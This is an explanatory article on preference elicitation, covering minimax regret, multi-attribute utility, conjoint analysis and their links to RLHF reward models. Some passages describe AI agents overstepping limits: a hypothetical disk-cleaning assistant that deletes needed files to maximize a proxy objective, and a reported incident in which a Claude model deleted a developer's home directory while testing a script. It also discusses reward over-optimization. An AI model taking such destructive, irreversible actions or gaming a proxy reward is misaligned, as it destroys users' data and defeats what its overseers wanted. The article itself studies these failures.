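# Regret-Based and Value-of-Information Preference Elicitation for Aligning AI Systems

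## Acting for someone whose preferences are only partly known

Preference elicitation means learning what a person wants by asking questions, so that a computer system can decide or recommend on that person's behalf. Decision analysts and market researchers have long studied the problem, and AI researchers took it up as they began to build software that acts for its users. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) describes uses ranging from product websites to clinical decisions. Two people can face the same options with the same consequences and still want quite different things, so a designer cannot work out one right choice for everyone.

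Asking people to state their preferences in full beforehand rarely works. Campigotto, Battiti and Passerini (2015), in *Learning Modulo Theories for preference elicitation in hybrid domains*, explain that many people find out what they want only when they see some candidates, and few have the time to describe everything they care about. Turning a rough liking into a mathematical function is hard even for those who try. Ordinary problems can also be too large for this approach. Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006), in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, modelled the choice of a rental car with 26 attributes, such as size, manufacturer and luggage capacity, which combine into about 62 billion configurations. Even though they assumed that preferences break down into small groups of attributes, the model still had 435 unknown numbers,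 more than anyone would supply to rent a car.

An agent usually doesn't need to know all of a person's preferences to choose for them. When the choice is among an agency's cars, for example, preferences about cars it does not stock have no direct bearing, and neither do fine distinctions among cars that are certain to be worse than another available one. Boutilier and colleagues add that a near-optimal choice often takes only a fraction of the information needed for the optimal one. The practical problem is to learn enough about the person's preferences and to recognise when that point has been reached.

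### The disk-space assistant

Suppose an owner tells a software assistant to free disk space, and the assistant finds a folder of old files. It can delete them (A), move them to slow storage (B), or leave them alone and clear only a cache of temporary copies that the computer can rebuild (C). The value of each action depends on whether the owner still needs the files, which the assistant does not know. The numbers below are illustrative.

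| Action | Utility if the owner has no use for the files | Utility if the owner needs the files |
|---|---|---|
| A: delete the old files | 10 | −20 |
| B: move them to slow storage | 7 | −2 |
| C: only clear a cache | 1 | 0 |

Each column is a utility function: a numerical score of outcomes such that a higher expected score means more preferred. The expected score, or expected utility, matters when a decision can turn out in more than one way. It is the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability:

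$$EU(d,u)=\sum_{s}\Pr\nolimits_d(s)\,u(s)$$

Here $d$ is the decision, $u$ is the utility function, and $\Pr_d(s)$ is the probability that decision $d$ leads to outcome $s$. If the owner needs the files, a gamble that destroys them one time in ten and otherwise only clears the cache has an expected utility of 0.1 × (−20) + 0.9 × 0 = −2. Moving the files (action B) also has a utility of −2, so this owner would be indifferent between the two.

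Comparisons of this kind give the numbers their meaning. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (Braziunas and Boutilier, 2012) notes that a utility function is unique only up to a positive affine transformation. Multiplying every score by the same positive number, or adding any constant to every score, leaves the preferences over gambles unchanged. Comparing numbers across the two columns requires the further assumption that both columns use the same scale. Boutilier points this out in a footnote and suggests that readers who are worried about it think of utility as money, so the utilities in the table are given as money.

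A system that has to act on partial information needs a measure of how far a second-best decision falls short of the best one, so that it can judge whether another question is worthwhile. Boutilier and colleagues point out that a plain ranking of the actions doesn't provide this measure, though it would be easier to collect.

### Asking, updating and stopping

The assistant's owner has one of the two utility functions in the table. There are two common ways to represent the assistant's uncertainty about which one. The first is the feasible utility set, which contains every utility function consistent with the owner's answers so far. At the start, it contains both columns of the table. In the rental-car problem, each of the 435 numbers has a lower and an upper bound, and the set contains every utility function within those bounds. The second is a prior, which is the system's probability distribution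 over utility functions before the owner answers a query. With only two utility functions, the probability *p* that the owner needs the files is enough to specify the prior.

A query is a single question to the person. It may be a comparison of two outcomes ("Would you rather have this car or that one?") or a yes-or-no question about a value ("Is the utility of this car at least 0.6?"). People struggle with the second kind, so analysts usually recast it as a choice between the car and a gamble. If the best possible car has a utility of 1 and the worst has a utility of 0, the question becomes whether the person prefers this car to a gamble with a 60 percent chance of the best car and a 40 percent chance of the worst. A "yes" raises the lower bound on the car's utility to 0.6, and a "no" lowers the upper bound to 0.6.

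For the disk, the natural query is "Do you still need anything in this folder?" If the owner's answers are always right, either reply removes one column from the feasible utility set and moves *p* to 0 or 1. A system with a prior can also use answers that are only probably right. Boutilier assigns each type of query a false-positive rate and a false-negative rate, then applies Bayes' rule. If *p* starts at 0.3 and the owner answers correctly nine times in ten, a "yes" raises *p* to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07), or about 0.79.

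Elicitation puts these pieces into a loop:

1. Compute the best decision under the current uncertainty.
2. If that decision is good enough, take it and stop.
3. Otherwise, ask a query.
4. Use the answer to shrink the feasible utility set or to update the prior, and go back to step 1.

Boutilier and colleagues run this loop on a feasible utility set and stop once the max regret of the best available decision, meaning the worst loss it could still cause, is small enough. *RIGA* (2023) pairs the same loop with a genetic algorithm. If the analyst sets its tolerance to zero, the questions continue until the method finds the option the person prefers. A system with a prior can instead weigh the expected value of information, which is how much an answer should improve the final decision on average, against the time and effort the query takes. Both versions depend on the person's cooperation. Boutilier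 and colleagues say they assume users can answer the questions fairly comfortably, and they leave aside the effects of wording and the possibility that people form their preferences only as they answer.

### Repeated decisions and language models

The assistant in the example acts once, but many systems act repeatedly, and the usual model for them is the Markov decision process. At each step the system is in some state *s* and takes an action *a*. It receives a reward *r*(*s*, *a*) and moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on *s* and *a*. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and the best policy maximizes the expected sum of rewards, with later rewards discounted. In *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, Regan and Boutilier (2012) study the case in which the system knows how its actions change the state but does not know the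 reward. A set of feasible reward functions replaces the feasible utility set, and the system asks whether *r*(*s*, *a*) is at least some number *b*. Rewards are harder to elicit than one-off utilities, partly because every pair of state and action needs a number, and partly because people easily confuse a state's immediate reward with its long-run value, since a state can look good merely because it can lead to good states. Even so, a system may need to learn only a little of the reward function. In a small simulation of computing resources shared between two servers, with 900 pairs of state and action, Regan and Boutilier's procedure reduced the largest possible loss almost to zero while asking about only 12 percent of the pairs on average.

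Elicitation can be modeled with the same formalism. The "POMDP" in Boutilier's title is a partially observable Markov decision process, one whose state the system cannot observe directly. The hidden state is the user's utility function, the actions are queries and final decisions, and the policy specifies when to ask, what to ask and when to stop.

Developers of large language models collect preferences on a much larger scale, through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the standard pipeline. The prompt is the situation, the response is the action, and the language model is the policy. Developers first train the model to imitate good responses that people have written. Then annotators compare pairs of responses to the same prompt. In one pair, the prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. One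 model answers "Jacob Zuma", another names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises checking a recent source, and the annotator prefers the second response. The Bradley-Terry model turns such choices into numbers. It assumes that each response *y* to a prompt *x* has a hidden reward *r*(*x*, *y*), and that the probability of preferring *y* to *y′* depends only on the difference:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))}}$$

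Equal rewards give a probability of one half, a difference of 1 gives about 73 percent, and a difference of 2 about 88 percent. Developers fit a reward model, usually a language model with a single number as its output, so as to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. The result is a proxy reward: a learned score that stands in for what people want during training. In the last stage, called policy optimization, an algorithm adjusts the language model to maximize

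$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]-\tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The second term is a penalty that grows as the new policy π moves away from the reference policy π<sub>ref</sub>, which is typically the model from the first stage. The parameter τ sets the strength of the penalty. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) lists two common algorithms for this stage, PPO and GRPO, and a shortcut, DPO, which trains the policy directly on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

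The annotators' comparisons are queries, and the reward model is an estimate of a utility function. The standard pipeline ignores the uncertainty in that estimate. It fits one reward function to the pooled answers of many people, who may disagree, and then optimizes it as though it were correct. Adding a constant to the rewards of all responses to a prompt does not change the Bradley-Terry probabilities, so the comparisons determine only differences in reward. Bradley-Terry also requires transitive preferences, as *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* notes, so it cannot represent a group that prefers one response to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. The penalty is the only part of the objective that allows for error in the estimate. Liu and colleagues warn that without it the policy may exploit weaknesses of the reward model without improving in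 real quality, a failure researchers call reward over-optimization.

### Competent action on a wrong objective

In preference elicitation, the relevant kind of misaligned behavior is competent pursuit of the wrong objective. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) illustrates this with a mouse that learns to find cheese in a maze. During training the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner, so "go to the corner" earns almost as much reward as "go to the cheese". If the cheese is then moved, a mouse that has learned the wrong goal still runs efficiently to the corner. A mouse that got lost in an unfamiliar maze would also miss the cheese, but because it lacked ability.

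The disk-space assistant can go wrong in the same way without any training. Suppose its developers wrote the objective as "maximize free space across all drives". Deleting the folder then scores highest whether or not the owner needs the files. An assistant that finds the folder, deletes it and confirms the result has performed perfectly by that measure, even if the owner has lost files they needed.

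An incident in August 2026 looks similar but had a different kind of cause. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, the developer Sebastien Guillemot had asked Anthropic's Claude for a script to delete the temporary files that AI agents leave behind. While testing the script's safeguards, a Claude model deleted Guillemot's data folder, including a week of work. Tom's Hardware attributes the loss to a collision between variables, which is a programming error. That explanation involves no mistake about whether Guillemot wanted to keep the data. Elicitation addresses failures in which the code works but the objective is wrong, so a better estimate of Guillemot's utility function would not have fixed the script.

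### A set or a probability

The loop doesn't define "best" or "good enough", and their meanings depend on how the system represents its uncertainty. A feasible utility set records which utility functions are possible but not how likely each one is. Without probabilities, the system can't compute a weighted average over them, so methods that use a set judge each action by how badly it could turn out. With a prior, the system can compute that average, and the action it picks depends on *p*.

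Boutilier and colleagues favour the set. They argue that good priors over the utility functions of many different users are hard to get, while rough bounds are much easier. They also regard a good average as "cold comfort" to someone whose actual decision turned out badly, and they report that clients who used automated elicitation for purchasing wanted guarantees that they were not missing savings, even when that was unlikely. They acknowledge the usual objection that worst-case rules are too cautious and that a decision maker might as well form a subjective probability. Campigotto and colleagues add the practical objection that the worst-case methods they review cannot handle inaccurate or contradictory answers.

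The disk example gives some support to both positions. If nobody has opened the folder in ten years, that is evidence for a low *p*, and a feasible utility set that still contains both columns does not reflect that evidence. But if *p* comes from other users' habits, it may be badly wrong for this owner, who keeps the only copy of a thesis there. The assistant has to choose between limiting the worst loss and doing best on average, and that choice also determines whether it asks the owner before touching the files.

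## Multi-attribute utility theory: building and measuring a utility function

Whether a system represents its uncertainty as a set or as a prior, it needs a form for the utility function. Eliciting a separate number for every outcome is infeasible when there are 62 billion possible rental cars. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa gave the standard alternative in their 1976 book *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*. The analyst describes each outcome by its attributes, measures a small utility function for each attribute, and combines these functions with a formula. The formula is valid only if the person's preferences have a certain structure, so the analyst first asks the person questions to check for it.

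### Independence conditions and the formulas they allow

Panchal's *Multi-attribute Utility Theory*, a university course based on the book, sets out the conditions, which include preferential independence. A group of attributes is preferentially independent of the others if the person's ranking of outcomes that differ only in that group doesn't depend on the levels at which the other attributes are fixed. Color is not preferentially independent for someone who prefers red to blue on a two-door car but blue to red on a four-door car.

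Utility independence extends the requirement from certain outcomes to gambles. In Panchal's example, a fire department sends two ladder trucks. The analyst asks what certain arrival time for the first truck would be as good as a 50-50 chance of 1 or 5 minutes if the second truck arrives after 6 minutes. The analyst then repeats the question with the second truck arriving after 8 minutes. If the answer changes, the first truck's arrival time is not utility independent of the second's. Utility independence implies preferential independence, but the converse is not always true. Attributes are mutually utility independent when every subset of them is utility independent of the rest.

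Additive independence is stricter still. It requires that preferences among gambles depend only on the probabilities of each attribute's levels taken separately, and never on which levels occur together. It holds if and only if the utility function is a weighted sum:

$$u(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}k_i\,u_i(x_i)$$

Here $u_i$ is the utility function for attribute $i$ alone, running from 0 at its worst level to 1 at its best, and $k_i$ is a positive scaling weight. The weights sum to 1. (The terms of this sum correspond to what market researchers call part-worths.) If the attributes are mutually utility independent but the weights do not sum to 1, the multiplicative form applies:

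$$1+k\,u(x)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(1+k\,k_i\,u_i(x_i)\bigr)$$

The weights determine the extra constant $k$, because the best outcome must have a utility of 1, which gives $1+k=\prod(1+k\,k_i)$. When the weights sum to less than 1, $k$ is positive and the attributes are complements, so a good level of one is worth more when the others are good. When they sum to more than 1, $k$ lies between −1 and 0 and the attributes are substitutes.

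For three or more attributes, *Multiattribute Utility Analysis* (Keeney, 1975) gives conditions that guarantee one of the two forms without requiring the analyst to test every subset of attributes. One attribute must be utility independent of all the others, and each pair containing that attribute must be preferentially independent of the rest. Both forms require *n* single-attribute functions and *n* weights. Keeney adds that they may be good approximations even where the conditions fail somewhat. He also describes using the two-attribute version with a hospital nurse who ordered blood and had no scientific training. The attributes were the percentage of blood requests the hospital could not fill and the percentage of blood that expired.

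### A worked example with two attributes

Suppose the disk-space assistant has ruled out deletion. Its owner cares about how much space is freed (0 to 100 GB) and how long it takes to retrieve an old file (an instant to a day). These numbers are again illustrative.

The assistant starts with a standard gamble for each attribute. It fixes the retrieval time at one day and offers a choice between freeing 50 GB for certain and a gamble that frees 100 GB with probability *p* and nothing otherwise. The owner is indifferent at *p* = 0.7, so the utility of 50 GB is 0.7. A similar gamble between instant retrieval and a one-day wait gives a one-hour wait a utility of 0.8. The assistant then repeats both gambles with the other attribute at its best level. If the answers stay at 0.7 and 0.8, they support utility independence.

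Measuring the scaling weights requires comparing whole outcomes. The weight on space is the utility of the outcome with the best space and the worst retrieval time (100 GB, a day). This weight is 0.4 because the owner is indifferent between that outcome and a gamble with a 0.4 chance of the best outcome (100 GB, instant) and a 0.6 chance of the worst (0 GB, a day). The weight on retrieval time is 0.6 because the owner is indifferent between 0 GB with instant retrieval and a gamble with a 0.6 chance of the best outcome and a 0.4 chance of the worst.

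These weights sum to 1, as additivity requires. The owner can also test additivity directly by comparing two coin tosses. The first leads to either the best outcome or the worst, and the second leads to either 100 GB with a day's wait or 0 GB with instant retrieval. Both give an even chance of each level of each attribute, so an owner with additively independent preferences is indifferent between them, and the formula gives both a utility of 0.5.

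| Option | Space freed | Time to get a file back | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the files alone | 0 GB | Instant | 0.60 |
| Compress them | 50 GB | One hour | 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.76 |
| Move them to slow storage | 100 GB | One day | 0.40 |

A different owner might prefer the second coin toss because it rules out the worst result on both attributes at once. That owner's weights would sum to more than 1. With weights of 0.5 and 0.7, for example, the second toss has an expected utility of 0.6, and the first still has 0.5. The utility function is then $0.5u_S+0.7u_R-0.2u_Su_R$, where $u_S$ and $u_R$ are the utilities of space and retrieval time.

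The 0.4 weighs the move from 0 to 100 GB against the move from a day to an instant, not the importance of disk space in general. If the assistant could free at most 50 GB, the move from 0 to 50 GB would be worth 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 on the old scale. After rescaling to sum to 1, the weights would be about 0.32 for disk space and 0.68 for time.

### Overlapping groups of attributes

The driver whose favorite color depends on the number of doors has neither an additive nor a multiplicative utility function. Generalized additive independence (GAI), which Peter Fishburn introduced in 1967, allows for such cases by adding up functions of groups of attributes, and the groups may overlap. It holds when the person is indifferent between any two gambles that give the same probabilities to every combination of levels within each group. *Utility Elicitation* (Boutilier, 2014) gives an example in which color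 and doors form one group, with a weight of 0.4, and power and doors form the other, with a weight of 0.6. A red two-door car with 280 horsepower scores 1.0 in the first group and 0.65 in the second, so its utility is 0.4 × 1.0 + 0.6 × 0.65 = 0.79.

The overlap makes these functions harder to measure. Suppose the color-and-doors function gives a red two-door 10 points and a red four-door 5. An analyst could subtract 5 from every two-door entry in that function and add 5 to every four-door entry, then do the opposite in the power-and-doors function. Every car keeps its total, but the red two-door now has 5 points in the first function and the red four-door has 10. A question about one group's numbers in isolation therefore has no definite answer. Fishburn's solution is to choose a default level for every attribute. With color *c*, doors *d*, power *h* and defaults marked by a zero,

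$$u(c,d,h)=u(c,d,h_0)+u(c_0,d,h)-u(c_0,d,h_0)$$

The first two terms both include the contribution of the doors, and the third removes the double count. But all the terms are utilities of complete outcomes, and few people can compare outcomes that have more than a handful of attributes.

*Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (Braziunas and Boutilier, 2005) showed that most of the questions can be local. To ask about one group, the system sets default values only for the outside attributes that share a group with one of its members. For color and doors, that means fixing power. The system can then ask, "Given 280 horsepower, would you prefer a blue four-door, or a gamble with a 60 percent chance of a red two-door and a 40 percent chance of a blue two-door?" Braziunas and Boutilier prove that the answer cannot depend on any attribute the question leaves out, such as luggage space in another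 group. These questions determine the values within each group relative to its best and worst combinations. To put the groups on a common scale, the system still needs to ask two questions per group about complete outcomes. Their version of the rental-car problem has 13 groups and 378 unknown numbers, so 26 questions involve a whole car.

### How the question changes the measurement

The method assumes that a person who answers 0.7 to one gamble would give a consistent answer to an equivalent one. Analysts use two main types of question. In a probability-equivalence question, like those about the disk, the analyst fixes the outcomes and asks for a probability. In a certainty-equivalence question, like the one about the fire ladders, the analyst fixes the gamble and asks which certain outcome is equally good. For anyone who maximizes expected utility, both types produce the same utility function.

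Hershey and Schoemaker (1985), in *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement*, asked people for either a probability equivalent or a certainty equivalent, and later for a linked judgment of the other type. They found serious inconsistencies between the two in all four experiments. Their preferred explanation is that people asked for a probability treat the certain outcome as something they already have, so they see the gamble as a chance to gain or lose and become more cautious about it.

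*Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement Under Risk* (Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues, 2007) compared five types of gamble. Sixty-five paid economics students attended five sessions at least a week apart, one for each type. They valued two chronic health states on a scale where death is 0 and full health is 1. For the milder state lasting 38 years, the probability-equivalence question gave a median utility of 0.72, while a question comparing two gambles, with no certain option, gave about 0.49. The largest gap between any two methods was 0.39, assuming that each year of life counts equally. In contrast, *Do Probability and Certainty Equivalent Techniques Lead to Inconsistent Results?* found no average difference between the two main types of question in gambles over life-years and quality of life, though individual differences in opposite directions could cancel out in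 the average.

An attribute's scaling weight should shrink when its range shrinks, but *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (von Nitzsch and Weber, 1993) found that people adjust weights too little. *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) collects results on an index where 1 means full adjustment and 0 means none. Von Nitzsch and Weber's subjects averaged 0.34. In the experiments in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer, 1995), the index was 0.12 when people rated importance, 0.62 when they compared moves from worst to best, and between 0.63 and 0.78 when they traded one attribute off against another.

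Monat shows how poorly adjusted weights can change a decision. A buyer gives price a weight of 0.7 and gives fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. Three cars cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100, and the analyst rescales each attribute's range to run from 0 to 10. The cheapest car is worst or tied for worst on everything except price, yet it scores 7.0 and the most expensive scores 3.0. With fully adjusted weights, the most expensive car wins by 8.2 to 1.8. With an index of 0.62, the cheapest still wins narrowly, by 5.1 to 4.9. Monat built the example to expose the error, and accepts that in many analyses poor adjustment leaves the recommendation unchanged.

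The best-known inconsistency is between choosing and pricing. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) showed 173 students pairs of bets with nearly equal expected value. In one pair, the safer bet offered a 99 percent chance of winning $4 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1, and the riskier bet offered a 33 percent chance of winning $16 and a 67 percent chance of losing $2. With no money at stake, students chose a bet from each pair and, about an hour later, named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. In 42.5 percent of cases, they chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. The opposite reversal occurred in only 3.1 percent. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (1972), Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated the experiment with casino patrons in Las Vegas and reported that they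 also used different strategies for choosing and pricing.

### Constructed preferences and the analysts' reply

Lichtenstein and Slovic attribute the reversals to how people work out an answer. Someone setting a price starts from the amount to be won and adjusts downward for the odds and the possible loss, whereas a choice between two bets has no such starting point. Another of their experiments, with 49 pairs of bets, supports this account. The larger the riskier bet's prize was relative to the safer one's, the more people priced the riskier bet above the safer one (a correlation of 0.55), but the relative size of the prizes had no relation to which bet they chose (−0.03).

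Slovic and Lichtenstein later developed this into the claim that people construct many of their preferences while answering, partly from cues in the question. These cues can be quite irrelevant. Boutilier describes an experiment in which business executives wrote down the last two digits of their social security numbers before bidding for wine and chocolate. Those with numbers above 50 bid 60 to 120 percent more than the others. If the claim is right, a system can receive perfectly consistent answers and still be learning an effect of its own wording, especially if it asks only one type of question.

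Decision analysts have long treated a person's first answers as provisional. The last step of Panchal's procedure is to check for consistency and repeat the assessment where necessary. Keeney reports that two researchers measured twenty US Air Force pilots' utility functions for landing conditions and also had each pilot choose one situation from each of forty pairs. The researchers judged the match between choices and functions satisfactory. When answers conflict, the analyst can point this out and ask the person to think again, but the check can't show which answer was right, or whether the person had a settled preference before the analyst asked.

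Reconsideration alone may not be enough. Lichtenstein and Slovic ran a third experiment in which 14 students played the bets for real money and answered every question three times, with reminders of their earlier answers. The predicted reversal still occurred in 32 percent of cases, and the opposite reversal in 5 percent. But the reminders covered only earlier answers to the same type of question, so the students never had to reconcile their choices with their prices, which an analyst would have asked them to do.

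Analysts also try to ask better questions. McCord and de Neufville (1986), in *Lottery Equivalents*, propose comparing gambles only with other gambles, because people seem disproportionately drawn to sure outcomes. Bleichrodt and colleagues tested two such methods, which agreed when the analysis counted each year of life equally but not when it allowed later years to count for less.

A more modest response is to ask for less precision. Boutilier thinks that standard gambles demand too much of it and that a yes-or-no question about a bound is easier to answer, though it only narrows an interval. Butler and Loomes (2007), in *Imprecision as an Account of the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, argue that preferences themselves are often imprecise, and found that this could help explain reversals. One of Lichtenstein and Slovic's results counts against reading reversals as mere indifference. Their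 students rated the strength of each choice from 1 to 4, and the choices of the safer bet that they later reversed averaged 3.10, against 3.06 for those they did not. Reversals also go mostly in one direction, which suggests that the errors don't cancel out. An interval built from several answers to one type of question could therefore be narrow and still miss the value that another type would give.

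Even when an interval is wide enough to cover such disagreements, the same option can be best throughout it. Suppose one version of the question puts the disk owner's weight on space at 0.3 and another puts it at 0.6, with the rest of the weight on retrieval time. Compressing the files has a utility of 0.77 in the first case and 0.74 in the second. In either case, leaving them alone has a utility of at most 0.70, and moving them at most 0.60. Compressing is the best option for any weight between about 0.22 and 0.73, so the assistant can act without finding out which answer was better. If the two answers had been 0.6 and 0.8, the best option would change within the interval, and the assistant would need another query or a rule for choosing while the weight remains uncertain.

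## Conjoint analysis: inferring trade-offs from choices

In a standard gamble, people have to state a probability, which few of them ever do in ordinary life. Conjoint analysis, a market research method, uses the more familiar task of choosing between products. Respondents repeatedly pick the option they would buy from a small set, and researchers use a statistical model to infer from these choices how much each feature matters to them. Toubia, Hauser and Simester (2004), in *Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, reproduce a question from a study of Polaroid's I-Zone camera. Respondents choose among several cameras that differ in price, picture quality and other features, or answer that none is worth buying.

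Each camera description is a profile, which has one level of every attribute. The usual model is the additive one from multi-attribute utility theory, in which each level adds an amount, called its part-worth, to the profile's utility. Conjoint analysis estimates all the part-worths together from choices between whole products, rather than measuring each attribute separately.

### From choice shares to part-worths

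The usual statistical model is the multinomial logit. In the form that Wang, Zhang and Zhang (2024) use in *Large Language Models for Market Research*, the probability that a respondent chooses profile $j$ out of $k$ profiles is

$$\Pr(j)=\frac{e^{v_j}}{1+\sum_{\ell=1}^{k}e^{v_\ell}},\qquad v_j=\sum_f \beta_f\,x_{jf}$$

Here $x_{jf}$ is 1 if profile $j$ has level $f$ and 0 otherwise, $\beta_f$ is the part-worth of that level, and $v_j$ is the utility of the profile. The 1 in the denominator represents buying nothing, which has a utility of 0.

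If respondents must choose one of two profiles, the 1 drops out. Dividing the top and bottom by $e^{v_1}$ then gives

$$\Pr(1)=\frac{e^{v_1}}{e^{v_1}+e^{v_2}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(v_1-v_2)}}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model that developers use to train reward models, with utility $v$ in place of reward $r$. An annotator who compares two responses is in effect answering a conjoint question with two profiles. Conjoint analysis computes utility by adding up part-worths for attributes the researcher chose, but a reward model computes reward directly from the text, so nobody can simply read off how much politeness or accuracy adds to the reward.

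Solving the equation for the utilities turns a choice share $s$ into a difference in utility, $v_1-v_2=\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$. Suppose a company surveys users about monthly plans for the disk-space assistant (the numbers are illustrative):

| First plan | Second plan | Share choosing the first | Difference in utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 GB freed, one-day retrieval, $5 | 50 GB freed, one-day retrieval, $5 | 73% | 1.0 |
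| 50 GB freed, one-hour retrieval, $5 | 50 GB freed, one-day retrieval, $5 | 88% | 2.0 |
| 50 GB freed, one-day retrieval, $4 | 50 GB freed, one-day retrieval, $5 | 62% | 0.5 |

The part-worth of 100 GB is 1.0 relative to 50 GB, and that of one-hour retrieval is 2.0 relative to one day. Each extra dollar a month lowers utility by 0.5, so users would pay about $4 a month for the faster retrieval and $2 for the extra space. The model also predicts choices that the survey left out. A plan with 100 GB and one-day retrieval has 1.0 less utility than one with 50 GB and one-hour retrieval at the same price, so about 27 percent of users should choose the 100 GB plan. If the true figure were 50 percent, the additive model would be wrong for these users.

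One plan in each pair in the table is obviously better, which keeps the arithmetic simple. Real questionnaires vary several attributes at once, and a computer searches for the part-worths that make all the recorded choices most probable.

The absolute size of a part-worth is hard to interpret, because careless answers would pull all three shares toward 50 percent and shrink all three part-worths even if the users cared just as much. The ratios between part-worths are more meaningful, so Toubia and colleagues rescale part-worths before comparing them. Utilities from standard gambles are meant to predict which risks people would take, but part-worths might not predict this, because respondents never see a gamble.

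### Estimating each respondent's part-worths

A 73 percent share could mean that every user chooses the larger plan 73 percent of the time, or that 73 percent of users always choose it and the rest never do. To tell these cases apart, the researcher needs part-worths for each person, but 12 or 16 answers from one respondent are too few to estimate a dozen part-worths reliably.

Hierarchical Bayes estimation supplements each respondent's answers with information from other people's answers. It assumes that each respondent's part-worths come from a population distribution, usually a normal one, and estimates that distribution and the individual part-worths together. The algorithm alternates between drawing plausible part-worths for each respondent, given the current population distribution, and drawing a new population distribution, given everyone's part-worths. After many rounds, it averages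 each respondent's draws to estimate that person's part-worths.

This pulls each estimate toward the population mean, most strongly for people whose own answers provide little information. Suppose the part-worth of one-hour retrieval has a mean of 2.0 and a variance of 1 across users. One user's choices alone give an estimate of 5.0, with an error variance of 2. Weighting each figure by the inverse of its variance gives a combined estimate of (2.0 × 1 + 5.0 × 0.5) / 1.5 = 3.0. If further questions reduced the error variance to 0.25 and the user's choices alone still gave 5.0, the combined estimate would rise to 4.4.

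The population distribution acts as a prior over utility functions, which the researcher learns from data instead of guessing. This prior works well for typical people, but someone with unusual preferences, like the owner who keeps the only copy of a thesis in an old folder, has to answer more questions before the estimate reflects them. The standard pipeline for training language models from human feedback does not estimate each person's preferences separately.

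### Adapting the questions

Some questions are more informative than others. With two options, the information in an answer is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of choosing the first option. This product is 0.25 for a question that splits people evenly and 0.09 for one that 90 percent answer the same way. Researchers therefore try to offer options of similar utility, a principle called utility balance. But to know which options are balanced, they need the part-worths they are trying to estimate. One solution, aggregate customization, is to estimate rough part-worths in a pretest and use them to design a single questionnaire for everyone.

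The polyhedral method adapts the questions to each respondent. Toubia, Simester and colleagues introduced it in *Fast Polyhedral Adaptive Conjoint Estimation*, and the 2004 paper extended it to choices. The method keeps track of all the part-worths that fit the person's answers so far, which is a feasible utility set. Choosing profile 1 over profile 2 means that the part-worths $u$ satisfy $(x_1-x_2)\cdot u\ge 0$. Each inequality of this kind slices the set along a flat surface, so the set is always a polytope, a solid with flat faces. A choice among four profiles supplies three inequalities. To design the next four-profile question, the computer takes these steps:

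1. Find the polytope's analytic center, the point that maximizes the geometric mean of the distances to the faces. This point is also the working estimate of the person's part-worths.
2. Approximate the polytope with an ellipsoid around that point and find its two longest axes, the directions in which the part-worths are least certain. (Finding the longest axes of the polytope itself would keep the respondent waiting.)
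3. Find the four points where these axes meet the boundary. Each point is an extreme but still possible set of part-worths.
4. For each point, find the profile that a person with those part-worths would like best on a fixed budget, where every feature costs what it is worth at the center.

Because of the budget, the four profiles are about equally good under the part-worths at the polytope's center, so the cuts pass close to the center and each answer leaves roughly a quarter of the polytope. An uneven cut would usually remove less. With two options, a cut into 90 and 10 percent leaves an expected 82 percent, compared with 50 percent for an even cut. The respondent may still have a clear preference among the profiles, because their actual part-worths are probably some way from the center.

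A wrong answer can permanently rule out the true weights. If only one weight between 0 and 1 is unknown, the method repeatedly halves an interval. Suppose the true weight is 0.45 and the person's first answer wrongly implies that it is above 0.5. The method then discards every value below 0.5, so even perfect answers from then on can bring the estimate no lower than 0.5.

*Probabilistic Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* (Toubia, Hauser and Garcia, 2007) addresses this by assuming that a respondent picks the best of *J* profiles with probability *a* and otherwise picks one of the others at random. After each answer, the method keeps both the newly cut polytope and the old one, giving the new one a weight of about (*Ja* − 1)/(*J* − 1). With four profiles and *a* = 0.7, that weight is 0.6. The region that fits the answer then has a probability of 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25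 = 0.7, matching *a*, and the rest of the old polytope stays possible. The number of polytopes can double with every question, so when time runs short the program uses only those with the largest weights. The method can also start from an informative prior. Abernethy and colleagues proposed "robust" questionnaires for the same purpose in 2008, and *Ellipsoidal Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* offers another approach.

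Researchers have tested when adaptation helps by simulating respondents whose true part-worths they know. In the 2004 simulations, each respondent answered 16 questions. When respondents had similar preferences and answered accurately, the error in the hierarchical Bayes estimates was 0.418 with polyhedral questions and 0.692 with a standard orthogonal design, which balances the levels without using any answers. When their answers were noisy, the polyhedral questions did worse, with an error of 1.033 against 0.964. The 2007 simulations used eight questions and added the probabilistic version. The table gives the errors in the hierarchical Bayes estimates.

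| Simulated respondents | Orthogonal | Aggregate customization | Original polyhedral | Probabilistic polyhedral with informative prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy answers, varied preferences | 0.644 | 0.610 | 0.599 | 0.584 |
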